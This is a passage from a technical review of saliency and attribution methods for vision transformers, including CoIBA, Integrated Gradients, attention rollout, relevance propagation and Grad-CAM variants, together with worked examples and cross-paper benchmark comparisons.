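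Nalmpantis and colleagues tested Vision DiffMask on a vision transformer trained to count the red squares in a 3 by 3 grid of coloured squares. They reasoned that a correct map should highlight either all the red squares or all the others, since either set is enough to work out the count. In their examples, Vision DiffMask did this consistently, while Grad-CAM and two attention-based methods sometimes failed.

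The learned replacement $b$ complicates this result. If the mask hides all the red squares and the model still reports the right number, the model must be treating $b$ as red. If the mask hides the other squares instead, the model must be treating $b$ as not red. Either way, $b$ contributes to the answer, so the map depends partly on the learned value of $b$.

The maps also have hard edges and barely rank the patches they keep. Nalmpantis and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Removing the lowest-ranked patches changed the predictions less than it did with three other methods, but two of those methods did better when the highest-ranked patches were removed.

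Like ViT Shapley's explainer, the gates are a trained network that predicts which patches matter, so they can be wrong about an unusual image. Training was also unstable and could succeed or fail depending on the random starting point. Running the classifier on the masked image at least shows whether it still makes the same prediction.

### Limiting information with noise

Information-bottleneck attribution replaces hidden states with noise to varying degrees and penalizes the information that still gets through. The original method, IBA, worked at one chosen layer. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) adapted it to text transformers, and *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) extended it to CLIP.

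When a method intervenes on only one layer, its map depends heavily on which layer is chosen. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a photograph of a cannon. The layer 2 map from ViT-B/16 highlighted the barrel, the layer 5 map highlighted the top of the wheels, and the layer 8 map highlighted the bottom. No single layer gave the best deletion and insertion scores for most images.

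Their method, CoIBA, adds noise at many layers at once, from the fourth to the twelfth in ViT-B/16. Each patch $i$ has a single number $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1, which applies at every one of these layers:

$$Z_\ell^i = \lambda_i R_\ell^i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\varepsilon_\ell^i$$

Here $R_\ell^i$ is the hidden state that enters the layer and $Z_\ell^i$ is the one passed on. The token passes unchanged when $\lambda_i$ is 1 and is fully replaced by the noise $\varepsilon_\ell^i$ when $\lambda_i$ is 0. The noise has the same mean and variance as the layer's usual hidden states, so a replaced token still has typical values.

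For each image, CoIBA searches for the values of $\lambda$ that keep the target class probable while letting as little information through as possible:

$$\max_\lambda \; I[Z_L; Y] - \beta\, I[R_1; Z_1]$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In practice, the first term becomes the usual cross-entropy loss for the class $Y$. The second is the price, and $\beta$ sets how high it is. For one number in a hidden state that lies $r$ standard deviations from the mean, the Gaussian noise gives a price of

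$$-\ln(1 - \lambda) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1\right]$$

With $r = 1$, this is 0 when $\lambda$ is 0, 0.44 at 0.5 and 2.21 at 0.9. The search starts with every $\lambda_i$ at 0.993, so almost everything passes at first. A patch keeps a high $\lambda_i$ only if the prediction gets worse without it.

On ViT-B/16, CoIBA had an insertion AUC of 62.6 and a deletion AUC of 13.0, compared with 59.1 and 17.2 for IBA at layer 6. Combining separate IBA maps from all the layers also helped, but only on images the model was confident about. Giving each layer its own values of $\lambda$ worked less well than sharing them across layers.

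The main text of *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* sets $\beta$ to 1, but the supplement lists 10, so a researcher repeating this will have to choose a value.

Hong and colleagues say CoIBA guarantees that the discarded information is unnecessary at every layer it covers, but their argument has a gap. The penalty counts only the first noisy layer, which they justify by arguing that each layer shares less information with the next than it did with the one before. That doesn't follow, because a layer can also pass on noise added just before it, and this counts as shared information. However, no later noisy layer can contain more information about the starting states $R_1$ than the first noisy layer let through. This is arguably the more useful limit for a saliency map.

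Whether a patch counts as unnecessary also depends on which other patches remain. If either of a cat's ears is enough for the prediction, the method minimizes its loss by keeping one and replacing the other with noise. The discarded ear would get a low score even though it could have supported the prediction alone. Vision DiffMask has the same problem because it also searches for a small set of patches that preserves the output. CAAP can give both ears a high score because it tests each position separately.

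### Suppressing shortcuts inside the model

Hidden-state interventions can also test whether a map made by another method shows something the model uses. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) apply this test to shortcuts, which are features that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data. In Waterbirds, for example, a classifier can use the background instead of the bird.

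They compare saliency maps from three models: the classifier under examination, a model that predicts the shortcut attribute, and a reference classifier trained on data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. For each image, they divide the maps into a grid and rank the regions. They then remove whatever the reference classifier's ranking can explain from the other two rankings. If the remainders agree, the examined classifier seems to be looking where the shortcut is. The contribution of region $i$ to this agreement is the product of the two standardised remainders:

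$$c_i = z_{1,i}\, z_{2,i}$$

A similar calculation finds the regions that support the intended task. Achara and colleagues group the maps of many images into recurring patterns, because a shortcut may appear in different places in different images.

The evidence so far is only correlation between maps, so the study also intervenes by masking regions of the input and by suppressing or amplifying features inside fixed ResNets and vision transformers. Across five datasets, including chest X-rays and skin images, masking or suppressing the task regions made classification substantially worse. Suppressing shortcut regions while amplifying task regions generally narrowed performance gaps between subgroups. On most datasets and architectures, the interventions worked best when they were based on maps for groups of similar images.

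The product $c_i$ is positive when both remainders are positive or both are negative. If both models rank a region well below what the reference predicts, with remainders of −1.5 and −1.2, it contributes 1.8, the same as a region with remainders of 1.5 and 1.2. Achara and colleagues acknowledge this and analyse the two cases separately. A "shortcut region" on these maps may therefore be a place that both models largely ignore, and suppressing it would do little to remove the shortcut.

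## What gradient and attention explanations measure

Most of the methods described so far run the model again for every change they test. Gradient methods need only one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass starts at the target-class score and applies the chain rule layer by layer, which gives the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel and hidden state. The simplest attention methods need no backward pass, because the forward pass already produces the attention weights they display. Both kinds of method save much computation, but neither directly measures how removing a patch affects the prediction.

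### A gradient as a tiny intervention

As mentioned earlier, dividing the effect of a tiny intervention by its size gives a derivative:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x;\, do(h = h + \epsilon)) - f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

Multiplying the derivative by $h$ gives input × gradient, an estimate of how far the score would fall if $h$ were set to zero. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly as $h$ goes from its current value to zero.

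Networks seldom behave like that. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its derivative is 0, so input × gradient assigns $x$ a score of 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

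Softmax saturation causes the same problem in a confident classifier because it shrinks every gradient of the probability almost to zero. Taking the gradient of the logit avoids this, but it does not help with flat regions inside the network.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the image $x$:

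$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + a(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

For the flat function with a baseline of 0, the gradients at four evenly spaced points along the path (0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75) are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues report that computing the scores takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per image.

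Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among pixels. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller input along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input one half. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has a removal effect of 1. A score of zero from Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't prove that removing that part of the image would leave the output unchanged.

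The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so with a black baseline a black pixel scores exactly zero, however much the classifier depends on it. The scores therefore depend on the choice of baseline, much as interventional scores depend on the choice of replacement value.

### Attribution patching

The same first-order estimate works for activation patching. Exact patching of every patch token at every layer of ViT-B/16 would take 196 × 12 = 2,352 runs. Attribution patching replaces them with two forward passes, to get the hidden states of the source run $s$ and the target run $t$, and one backward pass on the target run:

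$$f\big(t;\, do(h = h_s)\big) - f(t) \;\approx\; (h_s - h_t) \cdot \nabla_h f(t)$$

The estimate fails when the gradient changes a lot between the two states. In the flat function, patching the value 0 into a run where $x = 2$ gives an estimate of 0, but the true change is −1. Patching 2 into a run where $x = 0$ gives an estimate of 2, which is double the true change of 1.

For a saliency map built like CAAP's, which copies states into a blank image, the probability is a particularly bad choice of score. Suppose the blank image gives "dog" a probability of 0.001 and the copied tokens would raise it to 0.9, a rise of about 9.1 in the log-odds. For that rise, the gradient of the probability at 0.001 gives an estimated gain of 0.009 in probability, about a hundredth of the real gain. The gradient of the log-odds would estimate the rise correctly if the log-odds responded linearly to the states.

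Interactions between tokens are harder to capture. A first-order estimate for a group of tokens is the sum of the estimates for its members, so it misses cases such as a pair of ears that affect the prediction only together. Averaging gradients over several mixtures of the two runs, as Integrated Gradients does, handles flat regions but requires more passes. Both versions need checking, because gradient estimates did not track exact patching in the robot-control model mentioned earlier. One check that takes little compute is to run the exact intervention on the highest-scoring sites and a random sample of the rest.

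### Grad-CAM and the choice of feature map

Grad-CAM was designed for the feature maps of convolutional networks. It gives each channel $k$ a weight, the average gradient of the class score over all positions, and adds up the maps with those weights. For tokens, with $F_{ik}$ the $k$-th number at patch $i$ and $N$ patches, this becomes

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial F_{ik}}, \qquad A(i) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k F_{ik}\Big)$$

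The weight $w_k$ averages a channel's gradient over all patches, so it is proportional to the effect of changing that channel slightly in every patch at once and doesn't preserve the gradient at each patch. If a channel has the value 2 at two patches, with gradients of 3 and −1, the average gradient is 1 and both patches score 2. Multiplying each value by its own gradient would give 6 and −2.

A transformer has no obvious $F$. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six candidates in each block:

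- the normalised tokens that enter the attention step
- the attention weights
- the output of each head
- the normalised tokens that enter the MLP
- the MLP's output
- the tokens that leave the block

The weights $w_k$ can also come from the gradients at the patches or from the gradient at CLS. With 12 blocks, that already makes 144 possible maps for one prediction. Wall and colleagues drew maps from a ViT-B/16 for a photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative.

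Maps from the last block can come out nearly blank. After the final attention step, patch tokens can no longer affect the CLS token, so the gradient of the class score with respect to them is exactly zero. The tokens entering that step still have gradients, and a popular software package, `pytorch-grad-cam`, uses tokens from this point in a block. In every block after the first, these tokens already carry context from other patches because earlier attention steps have mixed them. Wall and colleagues' description of them as free of such context is therefore true only in the first block.

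Few papers specify any of this. Wall and colleagues searched three open collections of computer vision and machine learning papers and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers.

| What the paper offered as its basis | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justified adaptation, or explicit use of one | 26 |
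| A citation to such an adaptation, without stating that the paper used it | 18 |
| Only the software package | 17 |
| Nothing | 13 |

The 26 papers in the second row contained 13 distinct adaptations. Most of the 175 papers used the maps only as illustrations, but 23 built them into a larger method, where the choice of $F$ can change the results. Wall and colleagues do not recommend one version, but their audit means that a benchmark score for "Grad-CAM" on a transformer applies to one implementation out of many, and that researchers can choose the map that looks best.

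### Attention rollout

The CLS row of a single attention table shows where CLS looked in one layer, but by then each token contains content from others. Attention rollout tries to trace it back to the original patches. It averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer to get a table $A^\ell$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

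$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(A^{12} + I)\;\tfrac{1}{2}(A^{11} + I)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(A^{1} + I)$$

The halves keep each row's sum at 1 and do not affect the ranking. The CLS row of $R$ is the map.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens: CLS, patch A and patch B. In both layers CLS gives them weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. In the first layer, A and B each give CLS 0, A 0.2 and B 0.8. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(A^1 + I) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

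and the CLS row of the second layer's matrix is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Multiplying the two gives

- patch A: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37
- patch B: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

The CLS token attends to A three times as much as to B, but attention rollout gives the two much closer scores because the first layer mixed much of B's information into A's token.

Attention rollout doesn't depend on the class, so the map would stay the same if the model's final linear layer were replaced with a classifier for a different set of labels. The calculation also leaves out value vectors, so a patch gets credit for attention even if its value vector is close to zero. All the entries are positive, so evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it. The equal split between attention and skip connection is a guess, and Raghu and colleagues' results on skip connections suggest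 that rollout exaggerates the mixing in the second half of the network.

### Bringing in the class

Gradients of the attention weights repair several of these faults together. A head's output is $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. If $g$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that output, then

$$\alpha_j \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial \alpha_j} = \alpha_j\, (g \cdot v_j)$$

Multiplying a patch's attention weight $a_j$ by its gradient gives $a_j\, g^\top v_j$, where $g$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention head's output and $v_j$ is the patch's value vector. The product depends on the class through $g$ and on the patch's content through $v_j$. It is a first-order estimate of how much the class score would drop if that attention weight were set to zero after the softmax. It can rank patches differently from attention alone. For example, if values are scalars, $g$ is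 1, and CLS gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch with value 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 to a patch with value 5, the products are 0.06 and 1.0, so the patch with less attention scores higher.

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) multiplies attention by its gradient in this way before rolling it out. Unlike ordinary rollout, the method processes each head separately, multiplying the results for head 1 across all layers, then those for head 2, and so on. It then discards entries that are not far enough above the head's average and combines the heads.

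The filtering gives cleaner maps, but the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Swapping heads 1 and 2 in one layer, along with the matching parts of the matrix that combines them, doesn't change what the network computes. The swap would change which tables this method multiplies together, though, so it could change the map.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and hands it back through the network, one operation at a time, until it reaches the patches. The governing idea is conservation: each layer passes on the amount it received. In a linear layer with $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to its term in the sum:

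$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}x_i}{z_j}\, R_j$$

If the terms are 6 and −2, the output is 4, and an incoming relevance of 4 splits into 6 and −2. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.)

Input × gradient scores don't add up to the output for attention or layer normalization. Attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. For $f = ab$ with $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, input × gradient gives 3 × 4 for $a$ and 4 × 3 for $b$, a total of 24 for an output of 12. Layer normalization divides each token by the token's own spread, so scaling the token hardly changes the result, and the scores add up to roughly zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalization as the main causes of unreliable explanations in transformers.

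Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, keep the total right by rescaling the relevance that goes to each of the two factors. In linear layers they pass relevance only through positive terms, so in the example above the term of 6 would receive all 4 units. They then combine relevance $R^\ell$ with the gradient of each attention table and roll out the result:

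$$\bar{A}^\ell = I + \text{mean over heads of }\big(\nabla A^\ell \odot R^\ell\big)^+$$

The plus sign means negative entries become zero, so the map cannot show counter-evidence. A later version by the same group dropped the relevance term and multiplied attention by the gradient.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive a separate rule for each kind of operation. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

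$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

A softmax over $N$ equal scores of zero still outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of its output comes from no input. Achtibat and colleagues assign that part to a hidden bias term, deliberately letting some relevance disappear. They report that most earlier attempts to conserve relevance exactly through the softmax could become numerically unstable. They also found the maps of vision transformers much noisier than those of language models, and use a special smoothing rule for the linear layers of vision transformers.

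Software can implement the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as one modified backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which applies LRP to forecasting models, expresses it as the input multiplied by a gradient with altered local derivatives.

*LibraGrad* changes only the backward pass. It treats the attention weights as constants, so within attention, gradients flow only through the values. It also treats the denominator of layer normalization and the gate inside the activation function as constants. Where two branches of the network multiply each other, and the contributions within each branch already add up to that branch's output, each branch gets half the gradient. With these changes, the contributions of the inputs and the network's bias terms again add up to the network's output. Other gradient methods, such as Grad-CAM, can use the corrected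 gradients, and most of them scored better in LibraGrad's tests.

Two objections apply to relevance rules in general. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that networks that give the same output for every input should get the same explanations, and show that LRP can violate this because its rules depend on how a network carries out a calculation. The second objection, from *Revisiting LRP*, is that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored the position embeddings, and so lost the relevance that comes from a patch's position rather than its content.

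### Complete totals and removal effects

An explanation can account for the entire output and still disagree with the effect of removing an input. In the earlier worked example, a head attended to CLS, patch A and patch B with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and values of 1, 2 and 5, and its output was 3.91.

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Weight × value, with attention held constant | 0.49 | 3.33 |
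| Removal effect when the token is left out | −0.62 | 2.17 |
| Derivative of the output with respect to the token's score | −0.47 | 0.73 |

The second row shows the values LibraGrad's rule gives for this head. Together with 0.09 for CLS, they add up to 3.91. But removing patch A would raise the output, because most of A's attention weight would go to patch B, which has a larger value. LibraGrad's rule leaves out this effect because it holds attention constant. The ordinary gradient includes it, as the negative number in the last row shows, but has the double counting described above. AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the softmax.

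A positive relevance score means that the patch's content contributed to the sum that produced the output, not that the output would have been lower without the patch. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) studies this gap. Someone who wants to know what would have to be missing from a photograph for the prediction to change needs to measure the effect of removing patches.

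### Two propagation methods from 2026

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, put a Grad-CAM map inside rollout. They rescale the Grad-CAM scores to run from 0 to 1, call the result a prior $d$, and multiply the attention from token $i$ to token $j$ by $d_i d_j$ before making each row sum to 1 again. The stated purpose of the pairing is to favour exchanges in which both tokens matter to the class. But the row normalisation cancels $d_i$:

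$$\frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}\, d_i d_j}{\sum_k \tilde{A}_{ik}\, d_i d_k} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{ij}\, d_j}{\sum_k \tilde{A}_{ik}\, d_k}$$

Only the token that receives attention is weighted. The patch with the lowest Grad-CAM score has $d = 0$, so its final score is zero whatever the attention tables contain.

Jo and colleagues measured how much each method's map for the predicted class differed from its map for the runner-up. On ViT-B, rollout scored 0.000 because it produces the same map for every class. A variant that uses gradients only to weight whole heads also scored 0.000 after rounding. The method by Chefer and colleagues, which is class-specific by design, scored 0.027, and Jo and colleagues' own method scored 0.259. Adding a gradient evidently doesn't guarantee that the map responds to the class. A low score is not always a fault, though, because the runner-up to one breed of dog is often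 another breed, and the evidence for both may lie in the same part of the image.

Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, go after rollout's equal treatment of heads and its fixed split between attention and skip connection. Their method, GradSkip, gives a head more weight if its attention falls on tokens with large gradients and if that attention is concentrated on few tokens. For each block it then estimates the share of relevance that should pass through attention:

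$$\beta^\ell = \frac{\sum |\nabla O^\ell \odot O^\ell|}{\sum |\nabla O^\ell \odot O^\ell| + \sum |\nabla O^\ell \odot O^{\ell-1}|}$$

where $O^\ell$ is the block's output. The idea is sound, but the formula doesn't quite do what Buratti and colleagues intend. A block that changes nothing has $O^\ell = O^{\ell-1}$, which makes $\beta$ one half, the same as in rollout, when it ought to be zero. The absolute values also erase the difference between evidence for and against the class.

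The starting point uses the gradients of the last layer's patch tokens, but these are zero in a model that classifies from the CLS token alone. Working code therefore has to take the tokens from an earlier point in the model.

### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known argument against reading attention weights as explanations comes from a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace, cited by Ayyar and colleagues, in which shuffling the weights often left the prediction unchanged. If many patterns of attention lead to the same prediction, the pattern the model happened to use can hardly be the reason for it. Attention maps also leave out what the MLPs do, though MLPs hold about two thirds of each block's parameters in ViT-B/16.

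Defenders can reply that a patch's content reaches CLS only through attention. If every other token gives a patch a weight of zero in every head and layer, that patch has exactly no effect on the prediction, whatever its value vectors contain, because this is equivalent to leaving the token out. The shuffling result is also weaker than it looks, because when many tokens hold nearly the same content, as patch tokens seem to in the last block of some models, any arrangement of weights gives nearly the same output. The same redundancy hides the effects of removing single patches.

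Ayyar and colleagues adopt the middle position of a 2022 paper by Bibal and others, that attention may be one explanation but not the only one. They add that a map should make sense to people, and they test their maps against records of where people looked. Agreement with these records is not evidence that a map is faithful to the model, and neither is agreement with object outlines.

A saliency map is meant to explain why the model chose one class over the others. A map that is the same for every class cannot do this, so the critics have the stronger case on that question. The defenders' argument supports a more limited use of attention. Very low attention to a patch throughout the network is a good reason to doubt that the patch matters, but high attention is only a reason to test it.

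A recent result from robot control shows how much an attention map can miss. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. In the last third of its layers, they replaced each layer's update to the hidden state with a running average of that update and earlier ones. To measure how much the hidden state depended on the object the model was supposed to handle, they painted over the object with the image's mean colour. At layer 18, this changed the hidden state by 5.6% in the original model and 8.7% in the altered one.

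The robot's behaviour also changed. Its average success rate rose only from 48.2% to 50.1%, but on one of the five sets of tasks it rose from 6.8% to 18.8%, and on three others it fell slightly. Input gradients shifted towards the object on all five sets. The attention maps looked much the same before and after, and the share of attention on the object barely changed.

Part of that similarity is guaranteed because the alteration begins at layer 13, and the model computes that layer's attention weights before the first altered update. The maps at layers 16 and 18 are better evidence because they come from states that had already changed. Zhao and colleagues altered how the model used information after attention had delivered it, which an attention map cannot show.

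### What each method costs

The table gives the work needed to explain one prediction of ViT-B/16.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Main memory needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 | 0 | All attention tables |
| Input × gradient, Grad-CAM, LibraGrad, AttnLRP | 1 | 1 | Hidden states saved for the backward pass |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | The same, plus the source run's states |
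| Integrated Gradients | 20–300 | 20–300 | As for one gradient, if run one step at a time |
| Leaving out one token at a time | 197 | 0 | One ordinary run |
| TIS | 1, then 1,024 with half the tokens | 0 | One ordinary run, plus the masks |
| RISE | 4,000–8,000 | 0 | One ordinary run |

Buratti and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations, in billions, needed to produce one saliency map: 140,927 for RISE, 17,809 for TIS, 4,919 for ViT-CX, 378 for the method by Chefer and colleagues, 69 for GradSkip and 67 for AttnLRP. These totals are consistent with about 35 billion operations per forward pass, which means AttnLRP requires the equivalent of about two passes and RISE about 4,000.

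Interventional methods use less memory than gradient methods, because a backward pass needs the hidden states from the forward pass, which an ordinary run can discard. Programs can save only some of these states and recompute the rest, and the extra memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers, according to LibraGrad's comparison. The difference hardly matters for ViT-B/16, whose 144 attention tables together take up about 22 megabytes at standard precision. It matters more for models with billions of parameters, which is why AtMan avoids gradients.

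TIS takes less than half a second per image on a modern graphics card, so someone investigating a single strange prediction gains little by settling for a faster estimate. Over a million images, TIS would take more than four days, so the time saved matters more.

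## Results of direct comparisons and what the tests can show

Izadi and colleagues compared 11 methods in 2026 and found that CAAP, which they developed, did best. CAAP copies hidden states from a model's run on an image into its run on a blank image. The comparison used a random sample of 500 ImageNet validation images and four large vision transformers. The deletion test replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, and the insertion test restored those pixels in a blurred copy of the image. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, in points, for eight of the methods (higher is better).

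| Method | Main signal | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAAP | Copied hidden states | **30.8** | **41.5** | **37.0** | 33.3 |
| ViT-CX | Masked pixels | 22.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| RISE | Masked pixels | 16.3 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 12.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| Libra IxG+ | Corrected gradients | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | **35.8** |
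| TAM | Attention and gradients | 19.7 | 27.4 | 22.7 | 31.9 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method | Relevance and gradients | 14.8 | 22.2 | 10.6 | 29.1 |
| Attention rollout | Attention | −11.6 | 4.8 | 10.9 | −5.5 |

Most standard errors are about 1 point, so CAAP's lead of 8 to 11 points on the first three models is much larger than the noise. Izadi and colleagues also tested smaller and larger versions of these models. CAAP had the best difference on 13 of the 14 models tested on ImageNet, though it beat Libra IxG+ by only half a point on the Base-size DeiT3.

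Most of CAAP's lead comes from deletion. On CLIP-L/14, its deletion AUC was 34.4, compared with 44.3 for the next best method, while its insertion AUC was 75.9, about the same as RISE's 75.8. The lack of a clear lead on insertion is a little surprising, since a CAAP score is itself an insertion effect.

Izadi and colleagues discussed Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) and AtMan but tested neither, so their comparison does not show whether copying hidden states works better than leaving out tokens. The comparison also does not include a random saliency map, so it is hard to judge how much better than chance a score of 5 or 10 points is.

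### Where other methods beat CAAP

Libra IxG+ beat CAAP on DeiT3-L/16, with a combined score of 35.8 to 33.3. That gap is about two standard errors, so it may partly be chance. CAAP still had the lowest deletion AUC, but its insertion AUC of 64.8 was only fifth, behind 69.5 for Libra IxG+. Two members of the CAAP team also helped develop LibraGrad, the gradient correction used in Libra IxG+, so the team presumably ran that method properly.

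RISE scored highest on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that are unusually difficult for classifiers. With a ViT-B/16, it scored 23.1, ahead of Libra IxG+ at 20.7 and CAAP at 20.3. The best insertion AUC on these images was 34.8, compared with 87.8 on photographs of pets, so the model rarely gave the target class a high probability. The gap between RISE and CAAP is again a bit under two standard errors. Still, people often want an explanation because a classifier has done poorly on an image, and here RISE, a 2018 method that uses random masks, did at least as well as newer methods.

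On the pet photographs, CAAP beat ViT-CX 41.0 to 37.5. On Food-101, a set of food pictures, CAAP led Libra IxG+ by only 1.0 point, and ViT-CX had the best deletion AUC.

CAAP also scored below ViT-CX and Grad-CAM in the pointing game on DINOv2-L/14. ViT-CX hit the object in 45.3% of images (58 of 128), Grad-CAM in 43.8% (56) and CAAP in 41.4% (53). Each percentage has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the differences are too small to rank the three methods. On the other three large models, CAAP won by 12 to 20 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

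### The same methods in different papers

The earlier comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how little scores carry over from one paper to another. ViT-CX came first on every measure in the 2022 paper that introduced it. A year later, Englebert and colleagues found that their own method, TIS, clearly beat it. The table compares pointing-game scores (in per cent) for ViT-B, including those from the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

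| Method | Xie and colleagues | Englebert and colleagues | Izadi and colleagues | Nishankar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 86.4 | 70.0 | 67.2 | – |
| RISE | 73.3 | 75.3 | 53.9 | 73 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method | 77.1 | 76.8 | 35.2 | – |
| TAM | 77.9 | 73.7 | 28.1 | – |
| Attention rollout | 60.9 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 64 |
| Grad-CAM | 50.5 | – | 45.3 | 93 |
| SmoothGrad | 17.0 | 49.9 | – | 85 |
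| Integrated Gradients | 10.6 | 63.3 | – | 64 |
| *What counts as a hit* | *Inside the box* | *Inside the box, large boxes left out* | *Inside the outline* | *Inside the box* |

(SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image.)

Some of the gaps between studies come from the size of the target region. Nishankar and colleagues kept every image, and the average box covered 59% of the picture, so a random point scored 61%. Their 64% for Integrated Gradients is barely better than chance. Englebert and colleagues left out every image whose box covered more than half of it, which removed 2,892 of their 5,000 images. Their 63.3% therefore reflects real localization, although it is close to Nishankar and colleagues' 64%. Izadi and colleagues used object outlines, which cover less of the image than boxes do, so one would expect lower scores.

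The target does not explain the gap between 10.6% and 63.3% for Integrated Gradients. Englebert and colleagues credit the rule about large boxes partly to the ViT-CX paper, so the two tests probably treated large boxes similarly. If the remaining boxes covered more than about a tenth of the image on average, even a random point would have scored higher than 10.6%. Xie and colleagues got similar Integrated Gradients scores on their other two models, 10.7% and 7.7%. Scores below chance on three models suggest a problem with how the code chose the highest point.

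That choice matters a lot for Integrated Gradients because its maps consist of isolated bright pixels, and the pointing game uses only the brightest one. Summing the colour channels, taking absolute values or smoothing the map can each move the peak. Englebert and colleagues used the Captum software package with 50 steps between the baseline and the image. Xie and colleagues do not describe their settings for this method in the main paper.

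The fall in ViT-CX's score from 86.4% to 70.0% is harder to explain. Englebert and colleagues ran the code that the ViT-CX team had released. A different random sample of images would not account for the fall, because the standard error with 2,108 images is about 1 point. The two teams may have used different trained weights, since several sets exist for the ViT-B architecture. The ranking also changes, with ViT-CX 13 points ahead of RISE in its own paper but 5 points behind in Englebert and colleagues' tests.

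Deletion scores vary just as much. RISE's deletion AUC on a ViT-B is 0.16 in Englebert and colleagues' tests with black pixels, 0.23 in the ViT-CX paper and 0.43 in Izadi and colleagues' comparison. Comparing a new method's score with one copied from an older paper is therefore of little use. The older method has to be rerun under the same conditions, and even then the comparison may favor the new method, because the people running it know their own method best.

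### The fill can decide the winner

Englebert and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests with four fills, which shows how much the choice of fill affects the scores. The table gives their results for TIS and Integrated Gradients on ViT-B.

| | Mean colour | Black | Random | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion AUC, TIS | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Insertion AUC, Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
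| Deletion AUC, TIS | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Deletion AUC, Integrated Gradients | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| **Insertion minus deletion, TIS** | **0.42** | **0.40** | **0.38** | 0.28 |
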